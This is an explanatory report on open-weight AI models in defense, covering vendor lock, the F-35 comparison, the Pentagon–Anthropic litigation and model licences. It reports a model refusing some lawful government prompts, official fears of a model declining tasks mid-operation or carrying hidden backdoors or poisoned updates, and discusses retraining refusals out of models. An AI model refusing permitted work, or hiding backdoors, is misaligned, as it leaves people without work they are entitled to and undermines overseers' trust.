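# Open-weight AI models in defense as an alternative to dependence on closed labs

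## What open-weight models are and why defense ministries want them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make it work. A defense ministry with a copy can run the model on its own computers, change it, and keep it even if the developer later withdraws it. Under the better-known commercial arrangement, which ministries use for a good deal of their AI, the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model as a service. Open-weight models became an active policy question after Meta opened its Llama models to US national-security users in 2024 and the AI company Anthropic came into dispute in 2026 with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

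### Weights and who holds them

Engineers call these numbers weights. During training, a language model predicts the next word in many passages of text, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts billions of weights slightly to make the correct words more likely. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation) to produce an output from an input.

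Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, requires the weights, software to carry out the calculation, and computers with enough memory to hold both. The software converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through successive layers of weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Inference doesn't alter the weights, so the copy on a ministry's server stays the same however long it is used.

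A closed model usually runs on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The customer sends text in and gets text back, and the developer can update the model, filter what passes through it or end the service. A developer that releases weights gives up those powers. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that such a developer cannot withdraw access or moderate use, because people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a decentralized file-sharing system. NTIA also judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall, though it noted that users also get around some safeguards on closed models.

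"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system must come with the complete code for training and running it, and with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may withhold data that it cannot share if it describes them. An open-weight model can be released without any of this. Officials and analysts often say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are public.

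Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a navy's maintenance reports. Because this changes the weights, a ministry that holds them can fine-tune the model on its own, while the customer of a closed model can fine-tune it only as far as the developer allows.

A licence sets the terms on which others may use, change and share the weights. Some licences permit almost anything, while others include an acceptable use policy that lists the uses the developer forbids, which may include military work.

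### The networks on which defense work runs

The Pentagon separates its networks by how secret their data is. GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, is secure but unclassified, and more than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". A network is air-gapped if it has no connection to the internet, whatever its classification.

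Software on an air-gapped network cannot call a developer's outside servers, so the model has to run inside the network. Closed models can also be installed this way. Caballero and Jenkins (2024) report in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* that the CIA adopted a Microsoft model in an air-gapped cloud to analyze sensitive data, and Anthropic's closed model Claude was already in use on the Pentagon's classified networks before the dispute. But a ministry needs the developer's consent to install a closed model and depends on the developer for each new version. With an open-weight model, the ministry's own staff can copy the files onto the network without that consent.

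Caballero and Jenkins, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, also describe a small early example of building on open-weight models. Participants in an Air Force Test Center hackathon made prototypes that drafted flight-test plans and reports. They used versions of MPT and Falcon, two openly released model families, with 7 billion to 40 billion weights, and added a system that retrieved relevant documents for the models to use.

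By May 2026 the Pentagon also wanted open models on its most sensitive networks. It announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, and said that one aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and described open source as a new effort at the department. In a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton of the consultancy Strand Consult identifies Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup, as the source of open-weight models in this group. Many of the other companies supply closed models or computing. The Pentagon therefore tried to reduce its dependence mainly by adding suppliers, with open weights as one part of that approach. Breaking Defense noted that the announcements gave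 no deployment dates or prices.

### What a ministry hopes to gain

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is the fullest early statement of the military case for open-weight models. It was written when GPT-4 was the usual standard of comparison. On security, it argues that if the Pentagon runs a model on its own infrastructure, it may not need to certify an outside developer before putting classified material into the system. On reliability, it argues that closed models had drifted in performance over time, and that engineers with access to the weights can more easily find out why a system has begun to fail. Military users also have needs that a commercial developer may neglect, such as models that run inside a vehicle on little power.

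CSIS puts more emphasis on competition. Training a leading model takes very large datasets, scarce chips and expensive staff, which favors a few rich companies. Open models give smaller firms something to build on. They can also help a ministry that never deploys them, because having a usable alternative gives it more bargaining power with a closed supplier. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and asks for studies of the effect on cost, so its expectation of savings rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Its central argument concerns who can maintain a system after the sale, and draws on the Pentagon's long experience with aircraft.

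### Prime contractors and the F-35

A prime contractor is the company that holds the main contract for a defense system and answers to the government for it. Its leverage is its ability to get a higher price or better terms because the buyer would lose by leaving. Before signing a contract, the ministry can make bidders compete. Once it has bought several hundred aircraft and trained crews on them, leaving means writing off much of that investment. A supplier's leverage is limited by how much better its product is than the buyer's next best option, plus the cost of switching. If only the maker can repair the aircraft, a ministry that leaves may end up with aircraft that cannot fly.

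The F-35 fighter is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, puts the cost of keeping the US fleet going at $1.6 trillion over the life of the program. Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. Mechanics need engineering drawings, manuals and specifications to maintain both, but the government did not secure all of this technical data at the start. In Military Times' *US Air Force wants to avoid F-35 mistakes on sixth-gen fighter* (2023), Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, blames an acquisition philosophy under which the winning contractor owned a program for its whole life. He says the effect was to "create a perpetual monopoly".

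GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) reports that the F-35 has serious corrosion problems, which military maintainers cannot repair without the contractor's help because they lack the technical data. The contractor has too few staff to meet demand, so repairs take longer. The official data deliveries are static copies and often out of date, so the government pays for access to contractor-owned systems to see the current version. A ministry that rents a closed model is in a similar position.

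GAO uses the term vendor lock when a program must rely on its original supplier because it never obtained the data or the rights to use them. All five weapon programs GAO examined had experienced it. On one Littoral Combat Ship, a repair firm would not replace a broken crane motor unless the manufacturer was present, and the crew waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. The Army, unable to acquire full rights to the data for its Stryker vehicle, signed a support contract with the prime contractor in 2024, without competition, for about $534 million over five years. GAO had picked programs with known data problems, so the five are not a fair sample, but a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs found similar problems. Half of those that responded had gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive purchasing or in-house maintenance, and nearly half reported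 that the price of acquiring the data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time in which US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, and the share in which they could fly all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Missing data contributed to the decline, as did shortages of spare parts, slow depots and late software. GAO has warned about the data problem since 2014, but the program's recovery plan, which calls for an extra $13.7 billion through 2031, addresses every major problem on GAO's list except that one.

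In response to GAO's criticism, the contractor's side says the government has unlimited access to all data for operation, maintenance, installation and training, according to NTD's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Only Mission Capable About Half the Time*. Both accounts can be true, because the law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to data of that kind but excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data". Pentagon specialists told GAO that it is not uncommon for maintainers to need the excluded data to do a repair. They also said that a program has the most leverage to obtain data early, before it has committed to a supplier.

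### How far weights resemble technical data

CSIS argues that it is hard to get rival companies to bid for an aircraft's maintenance without its technical data, and that it may be just as hard to get them to bid for the upkeep of AI software without the model's weights. The software needs upkeep because conditions in the field change and the model must be retrained on new government data. The US Army has already shown that it will pay to keep its choice of vendors open in hardware. By CSIS's account, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower for its next assault helicopter because the bidder had not fully met the requirements for modular design, and it chose a vendor that gave full access to the technical data. Aircraft makers will often sell their data at some price, but CSIS thinks closed AI developers are unlikely to give their weights to other vendors at all, which leaves open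 models as the practical way to keep that choice.

Model weights are in one respect worth more than aircraft drawings. A buyer with the drawings still needs a factory to build the aircraft, whereas the weights are the model itself and can run on suitable computers. Making another copy of them costs almost nothing.

An engineer can look at a drawing and see what a part is for, while a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Layton argues that open-weight models let a government test for bias and make sure that systems comply with the law. A government that has the weights can test as much as it likes without the supplier's permission, but its inspectors cannot tell from the weights how the model will act in a case that nobody has tried.

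A ministry's independence also depends on its contract for the finished system. Ministries often rely on an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into working government systems. If the integrator fine-tunes an open model and keeps the resulting weights, the ministry can download the original model again but not the version it uses. It would then be locked in to the integrator instead of a closed lab.

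The comparison is weakest when a ministry needs a successor model. Weights serve much the same purpose as operating and maintenance data, in that their holder can run the model, repair its faults and adapt it. They do not show how to train the next one. That knowledge lies in the training data, the training code and the developers' experience, which correspond to the manufacturing and process data that the law lets an aircraft maker withhold. A ministry that obtained all of this would still have to pay for training, and CSIS reports that industry leaders have spent tens of billions of dollars on developing and deploying their best models. The gap matters more for AI than for aircraft because models become outdated faster. The Pentagon plans to fly the F-35 until 2088, whereas GPT-4, the leading closed model in CSIS's comparison, lost its lead within a few years. A prime contractor's leverage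 over the F-35 comes largely from repairs, while an AI lab's leverage over a ministry may come from supplying newer models, which a copy of last year's weights would only partly offset.

Two questions therefore need answers. Does owning an adaptable model reduce the leverage any single lab has over a ministry, or does that leverage pass to whoever trains the next model or integrates the current one? And what safety risks does ownership create, given that the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it, and an adversary can download the same weights?

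## Identifying what a ministry depends on a closed lab for

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an unusually well-documented conflict between a defense ministry and a closed AI lab. Records from the two federal courts that have examined it describe who could change the model, who could see how the military used it, and who could switch it off. The government changed its account of those powers as the litigation went on.

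### The contract and the two forbidden uses

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of models Anthropic made for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

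Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time, and after an 18-month review it cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects.

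The conflict began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

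Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, though the company also called them essential to its founding purpose. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who may rule out a use, and no planned operation depended on the outcome.

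Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defense work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

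On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated civilian work.

### The March designations and the California ruling

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. In early March Hegseth issued two, under separate laws. One was Section 3252 of the military title of the US Code, which Congress wrote in 2010 out of concern about malicious code and counterfeit parts. The other was Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) told the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit that the Section 4713 determination was dated March 3 but did not reach the company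 until March 19. By then Anthropic had sued over both designations, filing on March 9 in a California district court over Section 3252 and in the D.C. Circuit over Section 4713.

The government's reasons under Section 3252 came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He warned that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors (behaviors that appear only when a certain input is present). He also objected to Anthropic's conduct, writing that the company had sought an approval role in operational decisions, used the press against the department, and questioned the use of its technology during an active operation.

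There was little evidence for these claims. Michael based his claim of an "approval role" on a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The questioning was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection to that use.

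During the case, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude. Anthropic's executives declared under oath that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself and cannot be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before they approve it. On March 17 Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger in model updates. By the summary judgment stage, government lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

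On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She also held that Section 3252 did not apply, because it covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read those words as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found that Hegseth had not explained why he could not use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude. She pointed to an email of March 4, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI vendor.

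Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, agreed that a claim of national security cannot end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the petition for rehearing

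The D.C. Circuit had been more receptive to the government from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department secures vital AI during a war. At the May 19 hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

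On September 25 the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, relied on the wording of Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law requires no bad motive. Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He could therefore accept Lin's conclusion that Anthropic was not a saboteur and still rule against the company.

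The government had given up its claim about deployed models, so the majority relied on a different risk. It cited Anthropic's role in training and possibly updating Claude, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited government requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals. In one such case in the California record, the general commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

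The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and it excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent. It disagreed with Lin on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed. It noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

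Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive or deceptive manipulation because the word ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. Under that reading, according to the National Law Review, a software provider able to cut off customers for nonpayment could count as a risk because it might deny the government access.

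Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the petition on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the full court steps in, the Section 4713 designation stays in force, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, regardless of the outcome in California.

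### Seven kinds of dependence

A ministry may depend on a closed lab for several things, though commentators often describe the lab's power over its customer only as the ability to switch the model off. Anthropic did not have that ability in this case, and the Pentagon still considered itself too dependent. For each thing a ministry may need, the table gives the position under Claude Gov and the effect of holding a copy of an open-weight model instead.

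| Dependence | Position with Claude Gov | Effect of holding open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic forbade two uses, but could neither see nor block them | **Reduces.** Some licences forbid almost nothing; others include an acceptable use policy |
| Refusals trained into the model | Anthropic decided what training would discourage | **Reduces.** The ministry can retrain the model if it has the skill and can find the refusals |
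| Withdrawal of access | Anthropic could not shut off a deployed model, but lawful use rested on a contract | **Removes** it for the copy in hand |
| Timing of updates | The Pentagon tested each new model and decided when to install it | **Removes** it where a developer would otherwise change the model at will |
| Supply of new models | Only Anthropic could train the next Claude | **Leaves** it. The ministry waits for another release or pays for training |
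| Price | Up to $200 million over two years | **Reduces.** The weights may be free, but computers, staff and integration are not |
| Hosting | Partner platforms and commercial clouds ran the model | **Reduces.** The ministry can choose its host or become one, if it has the computers |

Contract terms caused the whole dispute, but in practice they were the weakest of Anthropic's controls because the company relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene. A department willing to break its contract could therefore have tried a forbidden use without Anthropic knowing. The model might still have refused, because its training can lead it to refuse a request regardless of who makes it or what the contract permits. An "any lawful use" clause does not by itself remove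 those refusals.

A ministry should work out which dependence concerns it before it gives up a closed model. If its supplier forbids a use it wants, switching to another closed supplier that accepts "any lawful use" may solve the problem, as the Pentagon did in its later agreements with other companies. Open weights offer more when the ministry wants to change the model's behavior itself or keep using a model after its supplier is gone.

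The table overstates the difference in two places. The first is the timing of updates. Anthropic delivered a fixed model and the Pentagon chose when to replace it, so the Pentagon already had much of the control over timing that open weights would give it. A ministry that uses a closed model through the developer's own service doesn't have that control. The second is access, where the 2026 interruption came from the customer. Anthropic had offered to help with a handover, while Trump threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

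That threat does provide some evidence about the Pentagon's dependence. Hegseth announced a break with Anthropic and in the same message required it to keep serving the department for up to six months. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced disrupted work and would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners moved faster, switching to a rival model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Replacing Claude was feasible but took time and work. A ministry that holds a model's weights would face similar work if it later changed models, but it could choose when to switch.

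Anthropic also depended on the Pentagon. It estimated that all the government measures together would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Lockheed Martin's position on the F-35 is much stronger because no rival can take over the aircraft's upkeep in six months. Hegseth's remark about many other vendors suggests he saw that Anthropic was easier to replace, but his threat to compel its services suggests he did not think those vendors' models were perfect substitutes.

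### Whether the ruling would reach open-weight models

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also apply to open-weight models, because their developers train them to refuse some requests too. If training a restriction into Claude counts as manipulating it, the same would seem to be true of a model whose weights are later published. Section 4713 applies to "any person", and on the majority's reading the developer's motive does not matter. No court has decided whether open-weight developers are covered, but the definition's wording offers them little protection.

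However, the facts that made the definition important would be different. The majority was concerned that Anthropic trains the model and might supply an altered version in future. The developer of an open-weight model cannot alter a ministry's own copy, and the ministry can retrain that copy to refuse less.

The law separately requires the Secretary to find, before designating a supplier, that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Retraining the model is an obvious candidate, and the developer of an open model could argue that the government can do this itself. The argument might still fail. The majority let Hegseth choose a clean break because reviewing each system would bring delay, expense and uncertainty, and retraining and retesting a model brings all three.

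A ministry can also retrain a model to correct only the behavior it has noticed. According to Lawfare, the government told the California court that it feared Claude had undisclosed guardrails built in to carry out the company's private view of morality. Holding the weights does not reveal such guardrails, so testers have to look for them by trying prompts, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a planted vulnerability, but the lack of evidence in one lawsuit does not establish that such tests would find everything. Government lawyers had also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, a term that fits open-weight models equally well.

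The risk could then move down the supply chain. An integrator that fine-tunes an open model for a ministry decides how the finished system behaves, so on the majority's reading it manipulates the model just as Anthropic does. The Pentagon could designate that integrator, or issue an order against the open model itself, and contractors would then have to stop using it in the work the order covers. Holding the weights protects a ministry from its supplier's decisions, but the government could still restrict what the ministry's contractors use.

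### The argument for sovereign control

Sovereign control means a government can run, change and keep a model without anyone else's permission. US officials argue for it mainly on grounds of authority, because elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than a software company, answer for the use of force. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, MeriTalk quoted acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

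Michael also argues that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot call a company to ask for an exception, or rely on a model that might decline a task for undisclosed reasons. The model's opacity makes this worse, because the department would have to trust the company's account of what it had trained into a system that neither of them can fully interpret. He therefore demands unrestricted terms, along with more suppliers and open-source models.

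These advocates have their own interests. Michael was the Pentagon's negotiator when he wrote the risk assessment, which the department's regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Thayer filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. NVIDIA also stands to gain, because it backs Reflection and sells the chips on which a ministry would run its own copies.

The practical argument is convincing about refusals. If a model refuses a lawful task during a battle, the reason doesn't matter to the people who needed the answer, and a ministry that can test and retrain its own copy is better placed to prevent such refusals. The argument is much less convincing about contract terms. The Pentagon knew of Anthropic's two limits while it used Claude, and it could have bought another model for the work they excluded. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military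 operation.

A supplier's limits can also be legitimate. Companies routinely sell goods for some purposes but not others, and Lin observed that a vendor does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. Most people would consider that refusal reasonable, even though it constrains the military.

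Some limits also convey technical information. Anthropic had tested Claude and judged it too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, much as an engine maker might certify an engine only up to a certain temperature. A buyer may have good reasons to overrule such a judgment but should want to hear it. The limit on surveillance conveys less technical information. It rested partly on how Claude might behave and partly on Anthropic's opinion that the law has fallen behind the technology, and in a democracy voters and legislators have a better claim than a company to settle that question. Sovereign control would let a ministry set aside both limits equally easily. The ministry would then have to produce its own evidence about what the model can safely do, because the developer could no longer insist on limits by contract.

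## Choosing a model: licences and suppliers

A ministry that wants its own copy of a model has to check what the licence allows and judge whether the developer is likely to release a successor. Developers can change their policies on both, as Meta has. It forbade military use of its Llama models, lifted the ban for selected governments in 2024, switched to a closed model in April 2026 and returned to open weights a few months later.

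### Meta's decision of November 4, 2024

Meta requires users of Llama's weights to follow an acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 3 forbids activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and its list of examples begins with "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same clause forbids work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US controls on arms exports. The policy for Llama 3.2, the newest version in the autumn of 2024, had the same ban. On a plain reading, a contractor that used Llama to help repair fighter aircraft would have broken the policy.

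On November 4, 2024, Meta made its Llama models available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the companies that support them. The announcement by Meta's president of global affairs, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), names fourteen partners: the defense contractors Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin and Palantir; the consultancies Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte; and the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Scale AI and Snowflake. It does not name any defense agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) put the number of agencies and contractors at more than a dozen, but its three examples were all companies.

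Clegg mentioned America's "closest allies" without listing them. A Meta spokesperson said the company would also share the technology with Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, according to Deccan Herald. With the United States, these countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Meta later added other allies, as it explained in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

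Clegg described uses ranging from office work to military planning. Oracle was building on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help national-security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models on secure clouds for sensitive data, and IBM offered them to agencies that run their own data centers.

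Lockheed Martin gave the most detail. Its engineers built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large quantities of data on the company's own premises. More than 40,000 US employees were already using it, according to Lockheed Martin (2024). The company also used Llama to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. All of this information came from the companies involved, and neither Meta nor Lockheed published a measurement of time or money saved. LMText Navigator was the only use with a reported number of users, and those users were a contractor's own employees. Open weights also reached the Pentagon through its existing contractors, including Lockheed, the prime contractor for the F-35.

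Clegg said openly that Meta wanted the global open-source standard for AI to be American rather than Chinese. He expected such a standard to emerge whether or not the United States took part, as had happened with Linux and Android. He also expected open models to bring faster innovation and lower costs. He wrote that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to follow international law and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a statement of principles that the United States and many of its allies support, but he announced no way to check that countries meet this responsibility.

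Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also saw a commercial purpose in Meta's announcement. The Open Source Initiative had just published a definition of open-source AI that Llama did not meet, and some members of Congress wanted export controls after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model. Meyer noted that US export rules can apply to open-source encryption software unless anyone may redistribute it without restriction. Meta had reason to fear similar rules for AI, and a model that the US military relied on would be harder to restrict. Meyer did not think the announcement responded to the Reuters report, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days.

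### An exception to the licence

The announcement did not mention the acceptable use policy. Bloomberg's report, as carried by NDTV, described the decision as an "exception" to the policy for US defense agencies and their contractors. The owner of a work can waive a licence condition for some users while holding everyone else to it. Meta kept the condition in its published terms, and its policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, has the same military ban.

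In November 2024, therefore, a Polish or Japanese defense ministry could have downloaded the same files as Lockheed Martin but would not have had permission to use them. Meta published no terms saying how long its exception would last or whether the company could withdraw it. Private agreements may settle these points. Seven months earlier, Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) had found it unclear how far developers' agreements with partners changed their public policies.

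It is also unclear which clauses the exception covers. The Llama 3.2 policy separately forbids users to create malicious code or to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A military cyber unit might want to write malicious code, and a ministry that retrained Llama to stop refusing lawful requests might be removing a safety measure. Permission for "national security applications" may cover both, but a careful buyer would want written confirmation.

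Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI* argued that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy and raised a moral dilemma for everyone who uses the software, including people who talk to Llama through Facebook or WhatsApp and might be contributing to military programs without knowing it. The charge of inconsistency is fair ethically but weak legally, since Meta wrote the policy and may waive it. The worry about Facebook users depends on whether Meta trains Llama on their conversations, which the article left open. Llama users need Meta's permission for military work, and the article's most useful point for a ministry is that an open-source system, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, can be used for any purpose without asking.

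In this respect Llama resembled Claude Gov, since a company drew the line in both cases: Anthropic by use, Meta by user.

### How other licences compare

Many developers of open-weight models avoid this problem by using Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work, and has no list of forbidden uses. People who pass on copies must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The copyright permission is irrevocable for users who meet these conditions. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent rights granted by the licence. The licence also provides no warranty, so a ministry that wants a company to be responsible for faults has to hire one.

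OpenAI released its two gpt-oss open-weight models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025 and, in a brief usage policy, asked users to comply with applicable law. In effect, OpenAI gave every downloader, including foreign armed forces, roughly the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon demanded from its suppliers five months later. Reflection planned to use Apache 2.0 for its model Beam, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026).

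Mistral's licence terms vary by model. The company released Mixtral 8x7B and, in December 2025, Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. In between, it released Mistral Large 2 under a research licence that let a ministry experiment with the model but required a separate agreement to put it into service.

Nvidia wrote its own licence for its Nemotron models. The October 2025 version allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, but a user's rights end automatically if they disable a safety guardrail without substituting a substantially similar one that suits the purpose. A ministry that trained refusals out of a Nemotron model would have to show that its own controls were an adequate replacement. The clause is vague, but it has some merit for safety because it lets users change the safeguards but not remove them altogether. Nvidia has revised the licence several times, so the terms depend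 on the version that comes with a particular model.

| Model and licence | Military use | Modification | Redistribution | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (Meta's own licence) | Forbidden, except for users Meta approves | Allowed, but the policy forbids removing safety measures | Allowed with a notice; names of derived models must begin with "Llama" | Meta may end it for a breach, and the user must then delete the files |
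| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Allowed if lawful | Allowed | Allowed with the licence and notices | Irrevocable while the user meets the conditions |
| Nemotron (Nvidia's licence, October 2025) | No ban in the licence itself; Nvidia's separate terms on trustworthy AI may add limits | Allowed | Allowed with the licence and a notice | Automatically, if the user removes a guardrail without replacing it or sues over the model |
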